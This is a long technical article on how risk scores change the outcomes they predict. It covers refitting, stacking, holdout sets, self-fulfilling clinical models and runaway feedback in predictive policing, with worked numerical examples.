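The response to each score is small and partly random. If a score is 0.2 above the target, diet and alcohol use each improve by 0.3 points on average, and a smoker has about a 5% chance of quitting. If the score is below the target, practitioners focus on other patients, so diets tend to worsen and some non-smokers start to smoke. In Liley's description, doctors can also respond to a high score by stopping any of the ten medicines, including those that lower the risk. On average, the response still moves the risk toward the target.

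Liley gives no figure for how much the risks still varied around the targets after twenty scores. Errors in the scores and limits on treatment explain part of this variation.

The weak response is probably another reason. Changes in diet and alcohol lower the log-odds by only about 0.45 for each unit by which the score exceeds the target, compared with 2 in the running example at k = 2. With a response this weak and a target of 27%, about 16% of a small initial gap between true risk and the target would remain even after twenty perfectly accurate scores.

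The simulation also favours convergence more than most clinics would, because its patients' risks differ mainly through factors that doctors can change. Cutting alcohol use from 10 to 0 lowers the log-odds by 2, while the whole range of ages changes them by only about 0.5. In the Scottish data, Liley and colleagues found that age contributed about twice as much to the score as the next-highest covariate they ranked.

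### Stacking in a real clinic

If doctors run out of effective treatments, true risk settles at the lowest level they can reach. Suppose in the running example they can lower the log-odds by at most 1 in total. The person's risk then stays at 0.36, and any further treatment prompted by new scores of 0.36 has no effect. The analysts have no record of treatments, so they cannot tell from one such score whether doctors have tried everything or have not yet done enough.

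Even when treatment works, doctors would have to act on twenty scores for each patient by the twentieth year, so the process must occasionally restart. Liley suggests that analysts could then fit the new first score to a holdout set, a group of people for whom nobody computes a score.

A restart removes outdated scores but also discards the correction they built up. With k = 2, the person's risk would jump from close to 0.2 back to 0.40 in the first year after a restart. If analysts restarted every five years, the risk would average 0.29 over each cycle. Risk recovers faster when responses are stronger, but stronger responses also amplify errors, as they do with noisy scores.

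No other research group appears to have published a test, an application or a detailed criticism of stacking. Liley wrote in 2022 that a real-world evaluation was impractical so early. Two years later, Liley and colleagues described how to replace version 3 of SPARRA, the Scottish admission score, with version 4. They wrote that family doctors would ideally act on the old score first and then on the new one, but judged even this stack of two scores "impractical".

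They proposed giving doctors the higher of the two scores instead, which makes the score slightly less accurate but avoids underestimating risk. In the running example with k = 2, the first two scores are 0.6 and 0.4, so doctors would see 0.6 and true risk would stay at 0.40. True risk would rise to 0.50 under naive updating and fall to 0.31 under stacking.

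## What if the effects last into the next round?

The rules for naive updating and for stacking both assume that the people scored each January are either new or no longer affected by last year's treatment. But some effects last. A patient who quits smoking because of a high score may never start again, and next January's record will list them as a non-smoker.

In their supplement, Liley and colleagues briefly treat the case where the same people return each year with their covariates as the doctors left them. They state that the rule for naive updating and the theorem about when scores settle both still hold. This is true of the score as a function if the record contains everything that doctors change, but it does not describe what happens to any one person.

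### The score settles while people move

Let s(x) be the score for people whose January record is x. Doctors act on it, the covariates become g(s(x), x), and the outcome depends on these new covariates. Analysts who compare January records with the year's outcomes therefore get

new s(x) = f(g(s(x), x)).

This is the old rule, applied to each record separately. It does not matter whether the people with record x are the same ones as last year. But a person who has record x this January will have a different record next January, so their doctor will read a different value of the function.

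Suppose refitting has already settled for every record. In the running example with k = 2, the settled score for a person whose risk is 0.60 is 0.47, and acting on that score lowers their risk to 0.47. They would return to 0.60 next January if the effect wore off, but if it lasts, they start the year at 0.47 and their settled score falls to 0.38, then to 0.32 the year after.

In general, let r be the person's risk in January and r′ their risk after the doctors have acted. A settled score equals r′, so

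log-odds of r′ = log-odds of r − k(r′ − 0.2).

If r is above 0.2, then r′ must lie between 0.2 and r, because otherwise the two sides of the equation could not be equal. If r′ were r or more, the left side would be at or above the log-odds of r and the right side would be below it. If r′ were 0.2 or less, the left side would be below the log-odds of r and the right side would be at or above it. The risk therefore falls every year but stays above the target, so it converges to a limit where r′ = r, which is possible only at 0.2.

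If we add up these equations over the years, the total fall in log-odds is k times the sum of all the past gaps between risk and target. Here the patient's own covariates preserve this sum, whereas in a stack the list of old scores does.

The argument holds only if the scores settle, which for records near the target requires k below 6.25, half the limit for stacking. With k = 2, the same people can return from the start, before the scores have settled. Their risk is then 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.27 after years one through four.

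Keeping the first score would lower the risk even faster than refitting it. The first score gives the correct risk for any covariates a person may have, so doctors who apply it to each new January record bring the risk to 0.40, 0.31 and 0.27, as stacking does. A refitted score already includes the effect of the coming treatment, so doctors who use it treat less.

### Changes that the record misses

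Doctors may also make lasting changes to things the score leaves out, such as blood pressure. The patient's risk then falls while their record stays the same. Last year's outcomes measure the risk these patients have this January, so the refitted score is correct when doctors act on it. Naive updating again follows the same path as stacking.

The supplement's rule is wrong in this case. It averages over the unobserved covariates as they were at the start, so it predicts a second-year risk of 0.50 instead of 0.31. The table shows true risk after the doctors have acted, with k = 2.

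| Year | Effects wear off | Effects last and the record shows them (settled score) | Effects last and the record misses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any score | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The benefit in the last column applies only to patients who have been with the practice from the beginning. Someone who joins later with the same record and untreated blood pressure gets a score close to 0.2, although their risk is 0.6.

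Stacking becomes dangerous when treatment effects last but the record doesn't show them. Every year, doctors would repeat all the old corrections on patients who still benefit from last year's. In the running example with k = 2, true risk falls to 0.17 in the second year and 0.01 in the sixth, then climbs above 0.6 by the twelfth. If the record does show the changes, every old score reflects the patient's new state, and stacking only becomes faster. The risk is then 0.40, 0.27 and 0.22 after three years. A hospital would therefore need to know how long the effects of its treatments last, and whether its records show them, before choosing a scheme.

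### Effects that fade

Many effects lie somewhere between permanent and temporary, as when some of the people who quit smoking start again. Let φ be the share of the total reduction in log-odds that fades between one year and the next. Once true risk is steady at some level r, each year's new help must exactly replace what has faded:

φ × total reduction = k(r − 0.2).

The total reduction is therefore (k/φ)(r − 0.2). This is the equation for the fixed point of naive updating with fresh people, except that k/φ has replaced k. Fading brings back the gap from the target, and slower fading makes it smaller:

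| Share that fades each year | Steady true risk, k = 2 |
|---|---|
| All | 0.47 |
| Half | 0.40 |
| A fifth | 0.32 |
| A tenth | 0.27 |
| A hundredth | 0.21 |
| None | 0.20 |

If a tenth of the effect fades each year, a mild response eventually has the same effect as a response ten times as strong on people with no effects left from earlier years. The stronger response would make the score cycle. With the mild response, the risk settles because each year's change is still small.

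### Populations with memory

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop the usual assumption that a population reacts to each model as if it were the first. Their transition map, Tr(d; θ), gives the new population that results from using model θ on population d. A population and a model form a stable pair if each leaves the other unchanged.

The main condition limits how much one round can change the population. If two populations are W₁(d, d′) apart and their models are ‖θ − θ′‖ apart, the distance between the next populations must be at most ε(W₁(d, d′) + ‖θ − θ′‖). If ε is below 1 and the institution keeps using the same model, the population converges to a single distribution.

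Retraining needs a stronger condition. Models refitted on two populations are at most B/γ times as far apart as the populations, where B and γ are the smoothness and strong convexity constants of the loss. One round of reaction and refitting therefore multiplies the combined distance by at most ε(1 + B/γ). If this factor is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable pair.

For populations without memory, retraining converges if εB/γ < 1. Brown and colleagues give an example where this condition is not enough once effects last into the next round. Suppose the loss is squared error, so B/γ is 1, and the average outcome is 1 + ε × (last round's average) + ε × (the prediction). The refitted model predicts last round's average, so each round multiplies the distance between successive models by 2ε. When ε is 0.6, retraining diverges, even though εB/γ is below 1 and the population would settle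 under any fixed model.

Memory adds no separate source of instability here, because the two conditions agree when both are written in terms of the same reaction. If the institution keeps a model in use, the model's effect builds up over the rounds to as much as ε + ε² + ε³ + … = ε/(1 − ε). Replacing ε with this eventual reaction in the old condition, εB/γ < 1, gives εB/(γ(1 − ε)) < 1, which rearranges to the condition with memory, ε(1 + B/γ) < 1.

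Using one number for both memory and reaction makes the theorem too strict for slow populations. In another example from Brown and colleagues, a share δ of the population responds to the current model each round and the rest stays as it was. With δ = 0.1, ε has to be at least 0.9, so the theorem cannot guarantee convergence. If the same proof uses separate bounds, m for memory and ρ for the reaction to the model, the condition becomes m + ρB/γ < 1. For this population, this reduces to the condition without memory for any δ.

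When higher scores lower risk, a slow reaction can stop a cycle, because each refit then gives (1 − δ) × old score + δ × h(old score), the same formula as replacing only part of the score. It can't close the gap from the target, because this kind of memory only delays the response. Permanent effects that the record misses accumulate instead. With k = 2, for example, a fixed score of 0.3 would lower a patient's log-odds by 0.2 every year, forever. Brown and colleagues exclude such populations by requiring ε to be below 1.

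Brown and colleagues also study groups that hear about a new model at different times. In a simulation with three copies of the Kaggle credit data, one group reacted to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.37% more predictions of "unlikely to default" than the slowest. Waiting for all the groups to catch up before each refit reduced the gap only to 2.09%, and it took fewer refits but more rounds in total. They concede that there is no clear way to check in practice whether a fixed transition map exists.

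### Small steps and long waits

A loan applicant may need months to build up a credit history that suits a new model. Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, model this delay as a Markov chain, a random process in which each new data point depends only on the previous one and the current model. The institution updates the model with one small gradient step after each data point instead of refitting it.

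Li and Wai assume that if any model were held fixed, the chain would eventually produce the same data that a population without memory produces at once. They also assume that small changes in the model change the chain only slightly. If the usual condition on sensitivity holds and the steps are small enough, the mean squared distance to the stable model shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of steps. When the population adjusts slowly, the steps must be smaller and the errors along the way are larger, but the model settles in the same place. In their simulation with the Kaggle data, the model took slightly longer to converge when applicants adjusted more slowly.

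An institution can instead keep each decision in place until most people have adjusted. Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, study populations in which a share λ of the old distribution remains after each step. After n steps under one decision, only λⁿ of the old distribution remains. Their method then adjusts the decision, accounting for how the population responds. They prove that this reaches the optimal decision, not just a stable one, if the loss is still sufficiently convex when the population's response is included.

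They test it with data from SFpark, a San Francisco pilot that adjusted parking prices to keep 60–80% of spaces occupied. About every eight weeks, the city raised the hourly price on a block by 25 cents if occupancy was above 80%, and cut it by 25 or 50 cents if occupancy was below 60%. The price was the running total of all past corrections, as in integral control.

Ray and colleagues estimate λ at about 0.959 per week for one block of Beach Street. At that rate, 72% of the old pattern would remain after eight weeks, so the city was correcting prices before drivers had fully responded to the last change. In the simulation, the new method reached the target occupancy at lower prices, while SFpark's own prices left occupancy far from it. The optimal price succeeds because this loss, unlike the usual loss for a risk score, measures the distance from a target of 70% occupancy and adds a small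 penalty for changing prices.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend in any way on the whole history of models, so the population need not settle. The tradeoff is a weaker kind of stability, in which a sequence of models is stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that the sequence produced.

### Does the starting point matter in the long run?

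As with stacking, people with the same record can keep different risks even when their average risk reaches the target. Whether the difference lasts depends on how quickly effects fade. Suppose earlier treatment lowered the log-odds of half of these people by 1. If all effects are permanent, the difference in log-odds never shrinks, and when the average risk is 0.2, that half has a risk of 0.12 and the other half 0.28. If every effect shrinks by a tenth each year, including the effect of the earlier treatment, only about a third of the difference in log-odds remains after ten years, but the average risk settles above the target.

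Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues (2018), in *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles*, found a similar conflict in systems that share a limited resource among many people. A central controller sends everyone the same signal, such as a price, and sees only the total use. Each person responds at random, with probabilities that depend on the signal. The researchers call the system predictable if each person's average use converges to a value that does not depend on how the system started, a property mathematicians call unique ergodicity.

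One sufficient condition is a form of contraction on average: two copies of the system that start differently and undergo the same random changes must tend to move closer together. Integral control can prevent this because its running sum of errors always depends on its starting value. Suppose each person either uses the resource or does not, and the controller receives the average of the last two totals. Every error is then a multiple of one half. A running sum that starts at 0 can reach only multiples of one half, while one that starts at 0.2 can reach only 0.2, 0.7, 1.2 and so on, so the two never meet. Fioravanti and colleagues prove that this rules out unique ergodicity whenever the possible actions, the target and the averaging weights are rational numbers.

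Their simulation shows a large effect, though an offset as small as this one might matter little in practice. Ten people share a resource, and the controller wants five of them to use it at a time. A high signal makes the first five people very likely to use it and the others very unlikely, and a low signal does the opposite. Both signals give an average total of five. Over 2,000 simulated runs, integral control kept the total on target, but the controller's starting value determined which five people got the resource.

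This dependence may not be permanent in the example. The average error is zero under both signals, so the signal moves at random and should eventually cross from one range to the other, though this could take many thousands of steps.

Fioravanti and colleagues also tried a controller that keeps 99% of its running sum at each step. The influence of its starting value died out, so each person's average use no longer depended on that value, but the total stayed slightly off target. The running example has the same trade-off when 1% of each effect fades.

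The comparison with stacking is limited because the controller has one running sum for everybody, while a stack has a separate one for each kind of record. A stack can therefore correct any difference that appears in the record, so only unrecorded differences can persist in this way.

Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*, apply these ideas to fairness in lending. Equal treatment concerns a single decision, while equal impact means that people's long-run averages are the same regardless of the starting point. A bank that offers a $50,000 loan to everyone without a past default treats them equally. But people with low incomes default more often on a loan of that size, and a default shuts them out of later loans. Limiting each loan to three times the borrower's salary treats people differently but may let more of them repay and build a credit history.

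Zhou and colleagues give a condition under which the effect of people's starting states fades, for cases with a finite number of possible states. There must be a single number of steps in which a person could get from any state to any other. A permanent ban after one default would break this condition, because nobody who was banned could become eligible again.

One simulation followed 1,000 US households from 2002 to 2020, in five trials. Each year, a bank refitted its score to each household's past default rate and whether its income was above $15,000. Average default rates for Black, white and Asian households fell to similar levels. But the simulation drew a new income for each household every year from the distribution for its race, so a household that was poor one year could easily be well off the next. Real poverty lasts longer, so the simulated households could escape their starting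 point more easily than real ones.

*humancompatible.interconnect (2025)* extends these definitions to several AI systems that feed into one another and provides software to test whether the long-run distribution of each person's outcomes depends on the starting point.

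## What if acting on the score raises the risk it predicts?

Some institutions respond to a high score in ways that make the outcome more likely. A bank may charge a higher interest rate to borrowers it expects to default, and a hospital may withhold a treatment from patients it expects to die. The function h, which gives true risk after someone acts on a score, then increases with the score instead of decreasing.

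Suppose the response in the running example is reversed. The bank charges its standard rate at a score of 0.2, and every extra 0.1 on the score raises the log-odds of default by 0.2. An applicant with a native risk of 0.6 gets a correct first score of 0.6, and the higher rate raises their true risk to 0.77. The bank refits the score to 0.77 and charges similar applicants even more the next year. With further refits, the score rises to 0.82, then 0.84, and settles at about 0.845.

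If h is increasing, the scores cannot oscillate. If the second score is higher than the first, acting on it leads to a higher true risk, so the third score is higher still. Scores that keep rising but can't exceed 1 must converge, and if h is continuous, they converge to a fixed point. If the second score is lower than the first, the scores keep falling and converge in the same way.

Whether true risk rises or falls depends on whether the person's native risk is above or below the target. Here the target is the score at which the bank charges its standard rate, which leaves risk at its native level. An applicant whose native risk is above the target gets a first score above it too, so their true risk rises above native risk and keeps rising. When higher scores do harm, naive updating leaves true risk further from the target than if there were no score, whereas when higher scores bring help,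 it leaves true risk between native risk and the target.

Stacking makes this worse. Liley's proof requires well-intentioned interventions, but the bank's response moves risk in the wrong direction. If the bank added a surcharge for every score in the stack, the same applicant's risk would rise to 0.77, 0.91 and then 0.98 over three scores, and it would approach 1.

### Two resting points

A stronger response can create several fixed points. Suppose the log-odds of default are 6 × (score − 0.5), so that both native risk and the target are 0.5. h then has fixed points at about 0.07, 0.5 and 0.93. Its slope at the middle one is 1.5, so each refit moves a nearby score further away. The slope at the outer two is about 0.4, so nearby scores converge to them.

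Imagine two banks that estimate the risk of this kind of applicant from different samples. One gets 0.48 and the other 0.52. If all later scores are exact, they develop as follows:

| Year | First bank's score | Second bank's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 14 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

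Each bank could point to its own records to show that its score is correct. A better first estimate would not solve the problem, because small real differences in risk grow in the same way. If applicants have native risks of 0.48 and 0.52, their risks end up at 0.06 and 0.94 even when their scores are exact from the start.

This cannot happen with a contraction, which has only one fixed point. Monotonicity preserves the order of the scores but allows the distance between them to grow. If we replace the 6 in this example with another positive number c, the steepest slope of h is c/4, and h has one fixed point when c is at most 4 and three when c is larger. A decreasing response of strength 6 would instead make the score alternate between the same two values, 0.07 and 0.93.

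Replacing only part of the score each year slows its movement but doesn't change the fixed points. But a temporary change in the bank's behaviour can have a permanent effect. Suppose an early mistake has left the scores of applicants whose native risk is 0.48 at the upper fixed point, about 0.92. If the bank charges these applicants the standard rate for one year and refits, their new score is 0.48, and later scores fall to 0.06.

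If the response is decreasing, a threshold can leave h without a fixed point. But a theorem of Tarski implies that every increasing h on the range from 0 to 1 has a fixed point, even if it jumps. For example, suppose a bank raises the interest rate for scores above 0.5, and this raises the risk of default from 0.3 to 0.7. Then both 0.3 and 0.7 are fixed points.

### Accurate models that harm patients

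Hospitals often judge a model by how well its predictions match outcomes after doctors start using it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can do well on this check while making patients worse off.

They call a model harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes under the new treatment policy than under the old one. They call it self-fulfilling if its discrimination, or how well it separates people who have the outcome from people who do not, stays the same or improves once doctors use it. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the probability that a random person with the outcome has a higher prediction than a random person without it, counting ties as half.

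One example is palliative radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital has been treating everyone and wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it now treats only those with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook and lose the treatment, even though it would help them more because their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

Suppose the two kinds of tumour are equally common, and six-month survival under treatment is 60% for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones. If patients with fast-growing tumours are no longer treated, their survival falls to 20%. The AUC then rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the difference in survival between the two groups is larger.

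Conversely, a model's AUC can fall because the model succeeds. In one example, half of the patients have a 60% risk of a heart attack and half have a 20% risk. If a new drug lowers the first group's risk to 30%, the AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.57. Someone who looked only at the AUC would keep the radiotherapy model and withdraw the heart model.

To interpret a change in the AUC, one has to know who received treatment before. van Amsterdam and colleagues work out all the cases for a model with one yes-or-no covariate:

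| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises, the change was | If the AUC falls, the change was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with the best outlook | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at the highest risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at the highest risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

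The model's accuracy on historical data doesn't affect these results. In simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared at ordinary treatment effects, sometimes with an AUC increase of more than 0.1. However, the table depends on the strong assumptions that the old policy treated everybody or nobody and that the mix of patients stays the same.

Calibration is a stricter check. A model is calibrated if the outcome occurs as often as it predicts, for example in 40% of the people given a prediction of 40%. The radiotherapy model fails this check after deployment because it predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But if analysts refit the model, it correctly predicts 20%, and the hospital continues to withhold the treatment.

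van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, it has changed nothing that matters. For each group, either the treatment stayed the same or it has no effect on the outcome. A score that has settled under naive updating is calibrated only on outcomes that follow its use, so it can still have a large effect, in either direction.

### Withheld treatment in intensive care

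*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how refitting could make such a prediction permanent. In its hypothetical example, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital doesn't offer them ECMO, they die, and the refitted model predicts a 0% chance.

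Now suppose ECMO improves until 30% of these patients would survive with it. A prediction of 30% would then be correct, because the hospital would treat them and 30% would live. But 0% would also remain correct as long as the hospital turned them away. Refitting cannot move the prediction from 0% to 30%, because the new data contain no transplant patients who received the improved treatment.

Doctors' forecasts can have the same effect without a model. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after resuscitation at one centre. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or died of organ failure or another arrest, possibly after doctors had limited their care. Groups of international experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital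 alive if support had continued.

At least one expert put this chance at 1% or more in 63.8% of the cases, and all of them did in 15.9%. The median estimate was below 1%, and at least one expert saw a chance of 10% or more in only 14.2% of cases. The experts knew that the patients had died, and nobody can check their estimates. The study therefore shows that some of these deaths may have been avoidable, but not how many.

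The German study *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. No patient with two or more bad signs within 14 days, such as absent reflexes or certain brain-wave patterns, later had a good outcome. Single signs were less reliable. Goetze and colleagues conclude that self-fulfilling forecasts are probably not the main reason these signs predict poor outcomes, though they can't exclude some effect, partly because the treating doctors knew the test results.

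The two studies are compatible. The German results concern patients with several bad signs, whereas the experts in the first study often disagreed about uncertain cases. The definitions of a good outcome also differ. Elmer and colleagues include patients who left hospital conscious but dependent on others, while Goetze and colleagues require a fair degree of independence after a year.

Acting on a forecast can prevent doctors from learning whether it was right, even when doing so does not change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome, from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. When a patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment, the record looks the same whether the patient would have died anyway or would have recovered with treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests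 giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients who received treatment despite a poor forecast. Analysts can do this only if hospitals record which decisions followed a prediction.

### Predictive policing as an urn

Feedback can also make a prediction look correct without changing the outcome. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a model of one police officer and two neighbourhoods, in which patrols do not affect the amount of crime.

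An urn contains red balls for one neighbourhood and black balls for the other. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gets one more ball of that colour. The share of red balls is both the current estimate of the red neighbourhood's share of crime and the chance that the officer patrols there.

If the neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the share of patrols settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls and the early draws. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run share between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

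Unequal rates lead to a more extreme result. Let p be the share of red balls, and let the crime rates be 10% for red and 11% for black. The chance that the next added ball is red is

0.10p/(0.10p + 0.11(1 − p)),

which is lower than p whenever both colours are present. At p = 0.5, for example, it is 0.476. The share of red balls therefore drifts downwards, and Ensign and colleagues show that all patrols eventually go to the black neighbourhood, although its crime rate is barely higher.

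Black balls can take a very long time to dominate this urn, because the number of red balls grows roughly as the 10/11 power of the number of black ones. Starting from a hundred of each, black would typically reach 90% only after trillions of recorded crimes. This happens faster when the rates differ more or when old records drop out of the data, as they do in real systems.

Ensign and colleagues simulated the urn with drug-crime data from Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had used in an earlier study. The two areas with the most police records started with 609 and 379 balls. Estimates based on public health surveys put daily drug offences there at 3.69 and 2.82, so the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols. When each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing per round, the simulation eventually sent every patrol to the first area.

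The runaway feedback is much weaker when residents also report crimes, since reports can come from places without a patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives the first area about 60% of patrols, a modest error compared with the correct 56.7%. But this calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, regardless of where the police go.

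The proposed correction is to discard some of the discovered crimes. If 90% of patrols go to one neighbourhood, analysts ignore 90% of the crimes officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. The chance of adding a red ball is then p × 0.10 × (1 − p), and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − p) × 0.11 × p. These are always in the ratio 10 to 11, so the proportions in the urn approach the correct ones. Analysts could instead keep every record and weight each one in inverse proportion to the chance of a patrol, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely than others to be in the sample.

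The correction can be applied without access to the prediction software because it only filters the input. Ensign and colleagues tested it on an implementation of PredPol, a commercial system that models crimes as if they were earthquake aftershocks. They simulated a year of patrols 300 times. Without the filter, the predictions varied widely between runs and did not approach the correct proportions. The filtered predictions were still noisy, but they fluctuated around the correct values.

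The filter assumes that officers who visit a neighbourhood find crime at its true rate. If officers search harder in one neighbourhood than another, the filter does not remove the resulting bias. It also cannot correct for a neighbourhood that is never patrolled, because there are no records to reweight.

### Changing the outcome or only the record

The higher interest rate in the lending example causes real defaults, while in the urn only the number of recorded crimes changes, not the number committed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* classifies these as different kinds of feedback loop, and some institutions have both. For instance, a bank's interest rates can cause defaults, and the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

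The two kinds of loop need different remedies. Reweighting works for the urn because it recovers a crime rate that patrols did not affect. Reweighting a bank's complete records would not change the estimate, which is already the true risk of default at current interest rates. To lower that risk, the bank has to change how it uses the score.

Recorded crime can even rise in a neighbourhood while true crime falls, if extra patrols deter some crime but also lead officers to discover more of what remains. The rise in recorded crime then leads police to send still more patrols there. Police who relied on these records could conclude that the patrols had failed to reduce crime.

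### What accuracy leaves undecided

In the two-bank example, scores of 0.07 and 0.93 are both exactly right, and both have an average squared error of 0.066. Accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer the bank whose customers rarely default.

Perdomo gives an example in which forecasts that match the outcomes on average are also the least useful. A forecast of p leads to a true probability of p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. No single forecast equals the probability it produces, but choosing at random, with equal chance, between 0.5 and a number just above it makes the forecasts match the outcomes on average. Their squared error is then about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. Forecasting 0 or 1 would reduce the error to 0.01, because the outcome would match the forecast 99% of the time.

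If the outcome is a default, forecasts of 0 and 1 are equally accurate but have very different consequences for borrowers. Perdomo also proves that predictors that pass this kind of calibration test are performatively stable. Such a predictor can look as though it simply forecasts well, because outcomes behave as if they were drawn from its predictions.

People can also make a system more accurate by adapting to it. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people made the same choice in five rounds and learned after each one what an AI system had predicted. The system never updated its predictions, but participants changed their behaviour and its accuracy rose. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that the system had improved.

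### Testing for an effect on outcomes

Simply comparing people with high and low scores cannot show whether the scores affect outcomes, because these people already differ in their covariates. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning the predictions at random. A coin toss decides whether those who act on a person's prediction see "yes" or "no". If the outcome is then significantly more common in one group, the prediction affects it.

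Let a and b be the outcome rates in the two groups. For a chi-squared test at the usual 5% level, they estimate the number of people needed in each group as

N = 3.84 × (a + b)(2 − a − b)/(2(a − b)²).

Detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 60% takes about 190 people per group, and between 10% and 11%, about 7,200. These figures are too low for planning a study. The formula sets the expected test statistic equal to the significance threshold, so a study of this size would miss a real effect about half the time. Raising the chance of detection to 80% takes roughly twice as many people.

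They applied the test to data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website that had randomly placed recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014), but they found no effect in the women's section (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's section was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. This shows that the statistics work on real data, but it gives no evidence about risk scores, because a position on a page is not a forecast.

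Predictions can still do harm when the result is negative, because a high score may raise risk for some people and lower it for others, and these effects can cancel out. A positive result may come only from a change in what gets recorded, for example if officers search more thoroughly when they see a high score. To rule this out, analysts need an outcome they can measure equally well in both groups.

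Two groups are also too few to reveal multiple resting points. In the example with two banks, scores of 0 and 1 lead to true risks of about 0.05 and 0.95. If risk followed a straight line between these points, the slope would be about 0.9 and refitting would bring everyone to 0.5. Under the actual curve, which has the same endpoints, refitting brings people to 0.07 or 0.93. To distinguish the curve from the line, analysts would have to randomise scores at several levels, including the middle, where a small change in score affects risk most.

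Random predictions can also be unethical, as when a wrong forecast might deprive a patient of life-saving treatment. An alternative is to monitor a model already in use. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) presents a method for distinguishing drift that predictions cause from other drift. The researchers tested it on generated data and on three datasets to which they had added the effect, so it is unclear how well the method would work in a hospital or a bank.

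## How can a score be updated without losing sight of native risk?

Under naive updating and stacking, analysts measure native risk only once, before anyone uses the first score. If native risk changes later, they see the change only mixed with the effects of treatment. Other ways of updating keep native risk, or a substitute for it, measurable while a score is in use, so they do not need successive scores to converge.

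### Leaving some people without a score

The most direct way is to use a holdout set, which Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues work out in detail. In the general practice, the computer would pick some patients at random each January and calculate no score for them. Their doctors would treat them as they did before the score existed, with every treatment still available. In December, analysts would fit the new score using only these patients' data. The new score would estimate current native risk, including any drift. If analysts update a score less often, they should choose the holdout set late in the period, so that the data are recent when the new score comes into use.

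People who had a score but received no treatment cannot replace a holdout set, because native risk includes the effect of the treatment that doctors would give without a score. Patients whose doctors choose not to use the score could serve as a natural holdout set, but only if both the patients and the doctors are typical.

In the running example with k = 2, a holdout set keeps the person's score at 0.6. Acting on that score leads to a true risk of 0.40 every year, compared with 0.47 once naive updating settles. The holdout set does not bring the risk to the target of 0.2, because reaching the target depends on how strongly doctors respond. If doctors strengthen their response to k = 4.48, true risk reaches 0.2 and stays there.

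The method assumes that doctors treat held-out patients as if the score did not exist. But a doctor who has seen hundreds of scores may have learned from them and now treat everyone differently. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues count such a lasting change as drift, and suggest that some doctors could see only held-out patients. Lasting treatment effects cause a similar problem. A patient who quit smoking because of last year's score still has a lower risk if placed in this year's holdout set. This problem is largely absent in pregnancy, since doctors usually decide about aspirin once per pregnancy.

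### How many people to hold out

A larger holdout set makes the next score more accurate but leaves more people without one. Suppose N people come through in one period and n of them have no score. Let c₀ be the average cost for a person without a score, for example the chance of pre-eclampsia, and c(n) the average cost for a person whose score analysts fitted to n people. The total cost is

c₀ × n + c(n) × (N − n).

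Each additional person in the holdout set improves the score less than the one before, so there is a best size between 0 and N. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues work out a simple case in which costs are measured as the excess over a perfect score and c(n) = C/n for some constant C. The total is then roughly c₀n + CN/n, which is lowest at n = √(CN/c₀), so quadrupling the population only doubles the best size of the holdout set.

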